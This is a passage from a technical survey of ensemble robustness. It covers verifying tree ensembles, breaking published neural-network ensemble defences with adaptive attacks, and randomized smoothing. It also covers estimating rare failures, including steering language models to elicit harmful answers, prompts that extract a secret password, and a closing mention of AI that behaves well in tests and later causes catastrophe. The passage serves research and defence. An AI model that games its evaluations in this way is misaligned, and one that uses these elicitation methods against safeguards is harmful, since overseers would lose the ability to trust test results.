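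For the other norms, verification of large-spread boosted ensembles remains NP-hard. Under L1, for example, the adversary has a single budget to divide among all the features. Trees differ in how much of this budget an attack on them uses and in how much it changes the score. Choosing the best set of trees to attack therefore resembles the knapsack problem, with budget used as the weight and score change as the value. Calzavara and colleagues give an algorithm that nevertheless runs fast in practice.

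### Robust trees on fraud data

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight training methods on six datasets, including one on card fraud. They looked for the radius at which an attack flips 10% of an ordinary random forest's correct answers, whereas earlier studies had mostly picked a radius for each dataset by judgement. The radius they found ranged from 0.06 for a set of credit applications to 0.00015 for the fraud data. The table gives the median results on the fraud data.

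| Method | Test error | Robust error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 23% | 90% | 0.3 seconds |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 24% | 97% | 2.2 seconds |
| Robust boosting (Andriushchenko and Hein) | 22% | 22% | 47 minutes |
| Robust random forest (Groot) | 23% | 24% | 2.5 seconds |

Groot, a method by Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer, accounts for the adversary when choosing each split. Here it nearly matched robust boosting and trained about a thousand times faster. However, verifying robust forests took longer than verifying boosted trees, often about ten times as long. Verification time also grew exponentially with the depth and number of trees.

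The fraud results are hard to interpret for two reasons. At the radius used, the attack should have flipped 10% of the forest's correct answers, but it flipped 87% of them for the forest in the table. Gerlach and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also warn that a model can appear robust by mostly predicting the more common class, and they suspect that some of the boosted trees trained on these data do this.

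A rule that approves every payment has equal test and robust errors, as robust boosting does in the table. Telling the two apart would require the robust error on fraudulent payments alone, which the comparison does not include.

Ordinary boosted trees are less fragile on some datasets. On census data used to predict income, their test error was 19%, and their robust error at a radius of 0.0033 was also 19%. Claims about the robustness of boosted trees therefore mean little unless they specify the dataset and the radius.

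### Which changes are realistic

A proof for one norm and radius doesn't cover larger changes, or changes that are small only under another norm. With r = 0.05 under L∞, the adversary can change every feature by 5% of its range but can't change even one by 6%. A real thief's limits are different, because he can easily choose another amount, perhaps by far more than 5% of the range, but can't make a new account ten years old.

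Categories such as the payment channel cause a further problem. Programs often store a category as one feature per option, with exactly one feature set to 1 and the rest to 0. An attack designed for images may change (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0.2), which doesn't represent any possible payment. A proof of robustness within a radius of 0.3 also doesn't cover a switch from one channel to another, because that switch changes two features by 1 each.

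*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that deals with such cases. It offers versions of common attacks that round whole-number features and keep exactly one option active in each categorical feature. It also gives less weight to successful attacks that lie too far from the original input, but the limit is generous. It allows enough distance to change every categorical feature at once, plus an amount for each numerical feature equal to the size of its median. An altered payment can therefore count as plausible without resembling the original.

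Other constraints link features. For example, a customer's largest payment this month can't be smaller than their average payment this month. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), only one earlier attack on tabular models could satisfy such constraints.

A proof that ignores these constraints also covers impossible inputs, so it is still valid for the possible ones, but the certified bound may be higher than necessary. An attack that ignores them may search inputs that could never occur and miss those that could. This may be why *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tables, found that disregarding constraints makes models look more robust than they are. *TabAttackBench* (2025) is another benchmark for attacks on tables.

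The mixed-integer program can handle many of these constraints exactly. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to require that exactly one option in a category is active, and how to penalize changes to some features more than others. The person using the program still has to work out which features a thief can change and how hard each change would be.

### Inputs far from the test data

The methods so far prove properties of the model only near particular inputs, usually those in a test set. An algorithm such as β-RoBoost, which uses only members that are robust at the input it receives, would need a similar check for every prediction. A test set of 10,000 payments contains about one account takeover, so even an excellent certified bound on that set would provide almost no information about takeovers. Searching the entire input space avoids the dependence on test data, but it can find problems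 on inputs that nobody will ever submit.

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for places where a model's output flips and then flips back as one feature increases. In their example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Any cut-off separates some very similar applicants, but it would not accept only the middle one of these three.

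The magnitude of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in the model's output, divided by the distance between the two outer points. If the output goes from 0.7 to 0.4 and back to 0.6 while a feature rises by 0.01, the magnitude is 0.2/0.01 = 20. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The tool Vikriti extends the mixed-integer program to solve for three unknown inputs at once.

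Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in a model they trained with XGBoost to recognise breast cancer. One of its features measures the number of indentations in the cells' outlines, and more indentations usually make cancer more likely. Within a tiny range, the predicted likelihood dropped sharply as this feature rose, then jumped back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this behaviour was anomalous. But the glitch occurs with one particular combination of values for the other 31 features, and the search that found it does not require that any patient has such values.

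They argue that glitches are a better sign of trouble than ordinary robustness violations, where a small change near a test input flips the model's prediction. In one model, they found 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs, but only 34 glitches. For 35 of the violations, the training data contained examples with different labels within the same radius, so a flip somewhere nearby was expected. For 137, all the nearby training examples had the same label, and for the other 86 there were too few nearby examples to judge.

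Glitches turned up in almost every model examined, but many of the searches included glitches with magnitudes as low as 0.001. At that magnitude, with features scaled from 0 to 1, a flip and its reversal can be almost the whole range apart. Such a pattern may be reasonable. For example, both very low and very high blood pressure can be signs of illness.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, measure how common sensitivity is instead of looking for one example. They call an ensemble sensitive to a feature, such as age or sex, if changing that feature alone can move the score by more than a chosen gap. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into regions where the score is constant, and the team's program, XCount, estimates how many of these regions are sensitive.

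Their small example has two features with two thresholds each, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 regions. Two neighbouring regions, separated by one threshold of the sensitive feature, have scores of −15 and 70. The difference exceeds the chosen gap of 80, so both regions count as sensitive. No other region does, so the result is two out of nine.

XCount estimates the true count to within a chosen percentage with a chosen probability, for example within 10% with 90% probability. On test problems with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, it solved 1,552 of 3,194 within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the next best method. It finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 distinct thresholds.

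Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit-scoring model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But this percentage counts all regions equally, regardless of their size or how many customers they contain. A model could meet the limit even if most customers fall into sensitive regions, or fail it because of regions that contain no customers. To estimate how many people are affected, the regulator would have to weight each region by the probability that a customer falls into it.

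## Adversarial attacks on ensembles of neural networks

A solver can often find the smallest change to an input that makes a boosted tree ensemble fail. Neural networks are usually too large for exact methods, so researchers rely on attacks, which can miss that change. Several ensembles of networks that looked robust had been tested only with weak attacks.

Most of the experiments below use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A common radius for CIFAR is 8/255 under L∞, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to about 0.031. Papers usually report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error.

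### Why averaging need not stop an attack

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives the usual argument for ensembles, which is that an attacker has to fool a majority of the members, and this is harder than fooling one. It adds that the members are often vulnerable themselves.

A change that fools one network often fools others, especially if they are similar. Because of this transfer, an attacker who works on only one member of an ensemble can make several fail on the same input.

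An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can attack it directly, without relying on transfer. A network's scores usually change smoothly with its input, so the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to lower the correct label's score fastest. The gradient of the networks' average is the average of their gradients, so the attacker can treat the ensemble as one large network.

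Suppose two networks each favour the right label by 1 point. The first loses 10 points per unit of change in feature 1 and ignores feature 2, and the second does the reverse. Changing feature 1 by 0.1 wipes out the first network's lead and leaves the second's untouched, so attacks do not transfer at all. But L∞ lets the attacker change both features by 0.1 at once, which wipes out both leads. The ensemble is exactly as easy to attack as its members. (Under L2 it would take a change of 0.14, so there the ensemble would help.)

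Averaging helps under L∞ if a change that lowers one network's score raises the other's. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a method by Kariyappa and Qureshi that trains networks to have opposite gradients. This approach has a limit, because two networks with exactly opposite gradients everywhere would have the same average score on every input.

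### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) tested three combined defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. The first, feature squeezing, compares a network's outputs on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. The second combines a network for all classes with specialist networks for classes that attacks tend to confuse. The third rejects an image if any of three unrelated detectors flags it.

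All three failed. The table shows the average L2 size of the changes that the attacks needed.

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

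Combining defences made attacks somewhat harder, but the image changes needed were still small, and on CIFAR-10 people could not see them. The second row looks odd, because evading the combination should be at least about as hard as evading one of its parts. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, so these figures are upper limits on the size of the change an attacker needs.

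He and colleagues suspected that transfer between detectors made the attacker's task easier. Changes designed to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third more than 90% of the time. Those designed for the third transferred to the other two only about 20% of the time.

### Diversity training

If similar networks share weaknesses, training them to be different might make an ensemble harder to attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three networks together to agree on the right label but disagree about the wrong ones. Given a picture of a dog, each network might assign "dog" a probability of 0.7 and divide the other 0.3 among three wrong labels, with no overlap between the networks. A change to the picture that pushes one network toward "car" should then have less effect on the others.

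Each network's probabilities for the wrong labels form a vector, which is scaled to length 1. Diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span. It is 0 if two networks have the same vector and 1 if all the vectors are at right angles. Training rewards both the logarithm of this diversity and an ensemble prediction that spreads out its probabilities. Without the second reward, the best solution would put all the probability on the right label, leaving no wrong-label probabilities to diversify.

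On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the diverse ensemble had an error of 6.56%, compared with 6.78% for an ordinary ensemble, although its individual networks were less accurate. The gains looked much larger under attack, but the attack took only ten steps per image. At radius 0.01, robust accuracy was 48.4% for the diverse ensemble and 23.4% for the ordinary one. At radius 0.02, it was 30.4% and 6.6%, respectively.

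In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the same published networks at radius 0.01. Larger steps reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 26%, searching for longer reduced it to 10%, and repeating the search from new starting points reduced it to 7%. A different kind of search, repeated a few times, then reduced it to 0%.

Pang and colleagues had also found less transfer between the diverse networks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if diversity reduces transfer, attacks developed on a substitute model should fail. Less transfer could therefore help against an attacker who cannot see the ensemble, but it does not stop one who attacks the average directly, as the example with two features shows.

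Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles on CIFAR-10. In the first, each network answers a different yes/no question about the class, and the ensemble picks the class whose expected answers best match the networks' answers. The new attack reduced its robust accuracy at radius 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%. The second, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks that store numbers with different precision. Attacking the plain average of their probabilities reduced its robust accuracy to 1.5% at the same radius.

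In the original results, the yes/no ensemble had an accuracy of nearly 40% at radius 0.5. At that radius, an attacker can turn any picture into the same grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5. A fixed classifier can then be right on at most about 10% of images from ten equally common classes, so the original attack must have missed many errors.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence masks its gradients when they do not point toward nearby changes that cause errors. The errors still exist, but a search that follows the gradient doesn't find them. This also happens with single networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that one network still seemed 16% accurate when an attack could change every pixel to any value, although the correct figure is 0%.

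The remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is complete, by an adversary who uses knowledge of that defence. Even a test that includes an adaptive attack can be inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences they examined, although nearly all had already been tested against some form of adaptive attack.

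In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) turned one network into an ensemble. The network receives noisy copies of an image at four resolutions, and the defence combines predictions from several of its inner layers. They observed that when a change to the image fools the final layer, the inner layers' predictions often remain correct.

CrossMax replaces the plain average of the members' scores, because a single member can dominate it. Suppose each of ten members scores "dog" 2 points above "car", and an attack makes one of them score "car" 20 points above "dog". The average lead of "dog" is (9 × 2 − 20)/10 = −0.2, so the ensemble outputs "car", although nine members are still right. The median lead is still 2. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no member or class stands out, then takes the median or another chosen rank for each class.

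"Ensemble everything everywhere" reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at radius 8/255, without adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered by an attack. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. According to the paper, the best earlier models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, stood at about 73% and 42% in August 2024. Attacks on the paper's model also produced changes that people could recognise, such as features of a cat when the target label was "cat", which the paper took as a sign of real robustness.

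In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its published code and attacked it on 100 test images. The table shows accuracy in percent at radius 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of automatic attacks that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also used.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
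| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Longer gradient search | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same search on a copy that uses a plain average | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging out the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of two tuned attacks for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The fourth row shows the effect of CrossMax. Input changes found by attacking a copy of the defence that used a plain average instead of CrossMax also fooled the real defence, while searching the real defence directly often got stuck. CrossMax had therefore made errors harder to find. The changes that fooled the defence were often still recognisable, so recognisable changes are poor evidence of robustness.

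An existing check would have revealed the problem. It modifies a classifier so that every test input has an error nearby, then runs the original attack to see whether it finds that error. The attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

The attack in the first version of the re-evaluation was also faulty, because a bug let it change images by up to ten times the allowed radius. Stanislav Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. They could not test the adversarially trained versions that produced the 78% and 51% figures, because those models were not public.

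*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines predictions on randomly altered copies of an image, giving more weight to the more reliable predictions. This weighting did no better than an unweighted mean against an attack that averaged out the randomness, and the paper calls such attacks an open challenge.

*AdROD* (2026) uses an ensemble of ten generated members to detect objects for self-driving cars. In its own tests, patterns that hid an object from the base model were much less effective against the full ensemble. However, attacks developed on a ten-member substitute for the target were weaker than those developed on a two-member one. A closer copy of the target should produce stronger attacks, so the search for patterns may have worked poorly on the larger substitute. If so, the ensemble is less robust than these tests suggest.

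### Boosting the robust margin

Voting can protect an ensemble when no single change to the input fools most of its members. In the construction by Montasser and colleagues, for example, no two classifiers failed at the same point.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) look for ensembles of this kind in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*. They use the boosting game in which the opponent can also choose altered examples, and maximise the smallest voting margin over all such examples.

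With two labels, they prove that this gives 100% robust accuracy on the training set exactly when, for every weighting of the altered examples, some base classifier has an edge. No boosting method can guarantee that result under a weaker condition. A 2021 method by Abernethy and co-authors requires more, because it counts a base classifier as correct on an example only if the classifier is right after every allowed change. Three networks that each fail after a different change would all count as wrong, although their majority vote is robust.

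Like the earlier boosting theorems, this one does not show that trained networks meet its condition. Zhang and colleagues report that their ensembles outperformed both earlier ensemble methods and large single models on standard benchmarks. The comparison with large single models is especially useful because running an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one of its members, so a fair test gives the single model more resources too.

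### Drawing one network at random

A randomised ensemble avoids most of this cost by running only one network per prediction. Earlier, random draws reduced tail loss when the opponent could only reweight the data. Here the attacker can also alter the input, but has to choose the change before the draw. If the ensemble draws network h_k with probability λ_k, its expected robust error is the average over inputs of

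max over allowed changes δ of Σ λ_k · [h_k(x + δ) is wrong]

where the bracket is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 otherwise. The maximum is outside the sum, so the attacker needs one change that fools as many members as possible. Finding the worst change for each network separately would overstate the error.

Suppose the ensemble draws each of two networks half the time, and 100 images fall into four groups.

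| Images | What an attacker can do | Expected error of the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | fool neither network | 0 |
| 20 | fool only one network (10 images for each) | 1/2 |
| 40 | fool both networks with the same change | 1 |
| 10 | fool either network, but only with different changes | 1/2 |

Each network alone has a robust error of 60%, while the draw has 40% + 10% + 5% = 55%. The whole gain comes from the last row. On the 20 images where only one network is vulnerable, the draw does better than that network but worse than the other, and the two effects cancel. Adding a clearly weaker network can therefore give the draw a higher robust error than the better network has alone.

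Rafael Pinot and co-authors proposed a randomised defence in 2020 and proved that a mixture of classifiers can be more robust than a single one. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on margin boosting, agree with the theory but report that carefully designed attacks defeat the defence in practice.

Gradient attacks can also make a randomised ensemble look safer than it is. Suppose one of two networks fails if a pixel gets brighter, the other fails if it gets darker, and their gradients are equally steep. The average gradient is then zero, so the attack doesn't move and finds no error, but either change would make one network fail, giving an expected error of 1/2. Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag argued in 2022 that standard tests had overstated the robustness of randomised ensembles, and found that such ensembles could be more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. In 2023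 they worked out conditions under which randomising helps, and proposed a boosting method for training robust randomised ensembles.

### A theorem about two networks

Adversarial training flattens the loss around each training example, which can make it harder to separate similar inputs with different labels. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) proves that combining two networks reduces the expected error on such inputs.

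Suppose two networks classify a similar cat and dog as "cat" or "dog". The first gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for the cat and 0.6 for the dog, so it labels the cat correctly with confidence but narrowly mislabels the dog. The second gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for the dog and 0.6 for the cat. Averaging the two gives the right label a probability of (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6 for both animals. If both networks favor the same label, averaging neither helps nor hurts.

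The theorem requires this pattern, confidently right on one input and less confidently wrong on the other, to occur with probability at least 42.5%. It also limits how sharply the loss can curve. It compares two simple networks with a single network of the same kind, and it bounds an average over pairs in the data, not the error after an attacker has picked the worst change within the radius.

Deng and Mu also propose a training method based on the theorem. It attacks the whole ensemble, then uses each altered image to train one member, usually one that already does relatively well on that image. The best ensembles of eight small networks had a robust accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 and 18.6% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. These figures are well below the leaderboard results from 2024. The comparison includes no single network, so it doesn't measure how much combining networks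 adds.

The comparison does show that robustness depends on how an ensemble combines its members' predictions. One earlier method had a robust accuracy of 36.8% on CIFAR-10 when the ensemble averaged its members' probabilities, but only 9.3% when it took the highest probability for each class. Taking the maximum lets one badly fooled member decide the answer. Diversity training reached 35.5% in the same comparison, which doesn't contradict the earlier fall to 0%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was about 82% here and over 93% in the original study, so these were different models.

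### Certified gains from smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a proof of robustness that holds with a chosen level of confidence. It adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs a classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The formula needs p above 1/2. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.21 for p = 0.8, 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99.

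The proof works because a small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. Many of the same points remain likely, so a label with a large majority before the shift must keep a majority after it. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the labels, and the formula gives the distance to that boundary.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, smooth the average of several networks. The right label's lead over its closest rival varies from one noisy copy to another. Averaging k networks multiplies the variance of this lead by

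(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

where ζ is the correlation between the networks' responses to the same noise. As k grows, the factor falls toward ζ, so the part that the networks share remains.

If there are two labels and the lead is normally distributed with mean c and standard deviation s, then p = Φ(c/s) and the certified radius is exactly σc/s. Averaging leaves c about the same but reduces s, which enlarges the radius. For ten networks with ζ = 0.5, the variance falls by 45%, s falls by 26%, and the radius grows by 35%. With ζ = 0.8, the radius grows by only 10%.

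In the experiments, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their best member's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest average radii, measured in L2 distance, were 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. An L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 size of up to 1.74, so a certificate at the average radius would not cover every such change.

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation for each noisy copy as a single network. The single network could use the same computation to process ten times as many copies, but that would only estimate its own p more precisely. Horváth and colleagues found that averaging enlarged the radius much more, because it can raise p itself. They also reduced the computation needed for certification by a factor of up to 55, by checking easy inputs with fewer copies when the required radius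 is known in advance.

The certificate proves that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the networks favour the wrong label on average under noise, reducing the variance makes the ensemble predict that label more often and increases the certified radius for the wrong answer.

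## Estimating rare failures of an ensemble before use

Attacks and certificates start from particular inputs. A bank about to use an ensemble also wants to know how often the ensemble will fail on inputs nobody picked, including failures too rare to appear in a test.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose an ensemble fails on each input with probability p, and a test on n independent inputs produces no failures. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the limit is about 3/n. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about three million inputs with no failures. If the ensemble fails on one of the n inputs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

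A test with no failures in n inputs can't distinguish between failure rates far below 3/n. With 1,000 inputs, an ensemble that fails once in 100,000 uses will pass 99% of the time, and one that fails once in a billion will nearly always pass. Over a billion uses, the first would fail about 10,000 times and the second about once. The 3/n limit also requires fresh inputs, so it no longer applies if developers fix the failures they find and rerun the same test.

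In the invented fraud example, a severe failure had a probability of 10⁻⁸ per payment. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes 300 million tested payments without a severe failure, or 25 years of payments at a million a month. The bank can test fewer payments if it knows that attempts to empty a company account make up one payment in a million. Catching all of 300 such attempts in a test limits the miss rate to 1%, and multiplying that by one in a million gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per payment. But the bank sees only one attempt a month, so most of the 300 would have to come from other banks or from simulations, and they may not resemble the attempts it will face.

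Unless the members fail independently, testing them separately does not reduce the number of tests needed to show that joint failures are rare. If each of three members passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the tests support an upper limit of 0.001 on each member's failure rate. With independent failures, the limit on the joint rate would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. Without independence, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.001, so the limit is the same as for a single member. For example, if all three members always fail on the same 0.05% of inputs, and each fails at random on another 0.05%, they fail together on about 0.05% of inputs, which is 500,000 times the one-in-a-billion figure. A majority vote fails when only two members are wrong, so even with independent failures at a rate of 0.001, its error rate would be about three in a million.

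### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling needs fewer tests because it draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. If P is the distribution in actual use, the estimate from N draws is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [x_i is a failure] · P(x_i)/q(x_i)

The bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average, provided that q can produce every failure that P can. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) justifies this method on the grounds that the number of plain samples needed to see even one failure grows as 1/p.

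Suppose the ensemble fails on every input in a region A and nowhere else, and A has probability one in a million under P. Suppose also that half of the draws from q land in A, with the same relative frequencies within A as under P. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. About 500 of 1,000 draws fail, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of 3%. Plain sampling would need about a billion draws for the same precision.

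There might also be a second failure region, B, which is as likely as A under P but has a probability of only one in a billion under q. Nearly every run of 1,000 draws would then miss B and give an estimate of one in a million, half the true rate. About once in a million runs, a draw would land in B with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate would jump to about 1. The average over all runs would be right, but almost every run would be wrong, with weights that look stable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

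Drawing a fixed share of the inputs from P keeps every weight bounded. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this method, called a defensive mixture, to certify a failure probability. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single draw can no longer push the estimate to 1. But a sample of 1,000 draws would still miss region B entirely 99.99% of the time.

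An adversarial search can help choose q because it looks for regions where the ensemble fails. On its own, it shows only that a failure exists. It may find a failure that would never occur in practice and miss a more common one.

Multilevel splitting avoids the choice of q. It requires a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure, and it estimates the small probability as a product of larger ones. If one input in ten passes the first level, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six levels, the failure probability is one in a million. At each level, the method discards the inputs below the threshold, copies the others and varies the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. Unlike the product of the members' failure rates, this product is valid without assuming independence, because each factor is measured only on inputs that passed the previous level.

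For an ensemble, the share of wrong votes could serve as the score, but it would be a poor guide to a failure like that of the 100 stumps, which all change their votes within a span of one euro.

### Sampling tests on language models

Most recent tests of these methods use language models, which usually pick each word at random and so can answer the same query in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

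Angell and colleagues get their distribution q by steering the model. They compute the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more common, and reweighting corrects for the steering. They also mix in the original model's word probabilities so that q doesn't differ too much from the original distribution.

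The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The plain-sampling estimates are themselves rough, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the new estimates are also far too small to check by plain sampling. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², but a paraphrase of the same request raised it to 0.15%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter. The results also depend on an automatic judge, which may miss some harmful answers.

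Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and estimated the true probabilities independently. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often and monitored the weights for signs of instability. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small language model, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the truth, averaged over events. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ could therefore mean a true probability anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

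*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a setting similar to that of a classifier, in which the inputs are random and the model always gives the same output for the same input. It estimates how often small models with one, two or four layers rank a particular word first, at probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that made the model rank the word first, so it estimated the probability as zero. An older method, which recombines parts of the model's activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate.

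Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because its errors were overestimates.

### Forecasting from near misses

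A test without failures is still informative if some inputs came closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows an unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

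On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

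The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which would be false if a thief adapted to the detector. It also needs a score with many possible values. A fixed classifier is either right or wrong on a given input, so its elicitation probability is always 0 or 1. The average probability that a deep ensemble gives to the wrong label could replace the elicitation probability, but the vote count of five equally weighted members has too few possible values (six).

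### Failure modes missing from the test set

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains when these forecasts are too high or too low. It shows that fitting a line to the top ten scores gives a forecast that is too high on average for nearly any realistic test size, which is safer than one that is too low. The curvature of the true tail can add to this error or partly cancel it.

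The forecast can be much too low when a rare kind of input has a far higher risk and the test set contains none of it, because the line then extends only the trend among ordinary inputs. For example, if 1 in 10,000 payments is an account takeover, a test set of 1,000 payments has a 90% chance of containing none. A forecast for a million payments would then be based only on the scores of other payments, although about 100 of the million would be takeovers.

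Schwarzer and Niekum built two experiments around this problem. In one, a program crosses a small grid while avoiding traps, and a few layouts have many more traps than the rest. The test set contains 0.15 of these layouts on average, so about 86% of the time it has none. The deployment set contains about three on average, so about 95% of the time it has at least one. In the other experiment, a language model must keep a password secret, and a few prompts are optimised to extract it.

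Schwarzer and Niekum train the model further to make its failures easier to forecast, penalising the squared gap between the forecast and actual worst scores. Used alone, this penalty can reward a model for failing more. In one illustrative run, the forecast for the worst leak probability was 35% and the true value was 93% before this training, and both were about 98% afterwards. In their main experiments, they therefore block any training signal that would raise an input's risk.

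With this restriction, the squared forecast error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst leak probability also fell sharply. Ordinary training against leaks was about as safe, but it improved the forecast by less than a factor of 20 and changed the model's other behaviour far more. On the grid, the forecast error fell by a factor of 14, or 52 after a simple correction. Both experiments used small models. The training data included the rare kind of input, so the results don't show that the method works for unknown failure modes.

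### Estimates without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating a network's failure rate from its internal structure, without finding an input on which the network fails. The center is concerned with AI systems that might behave well in every test and later cause a catastrophe.

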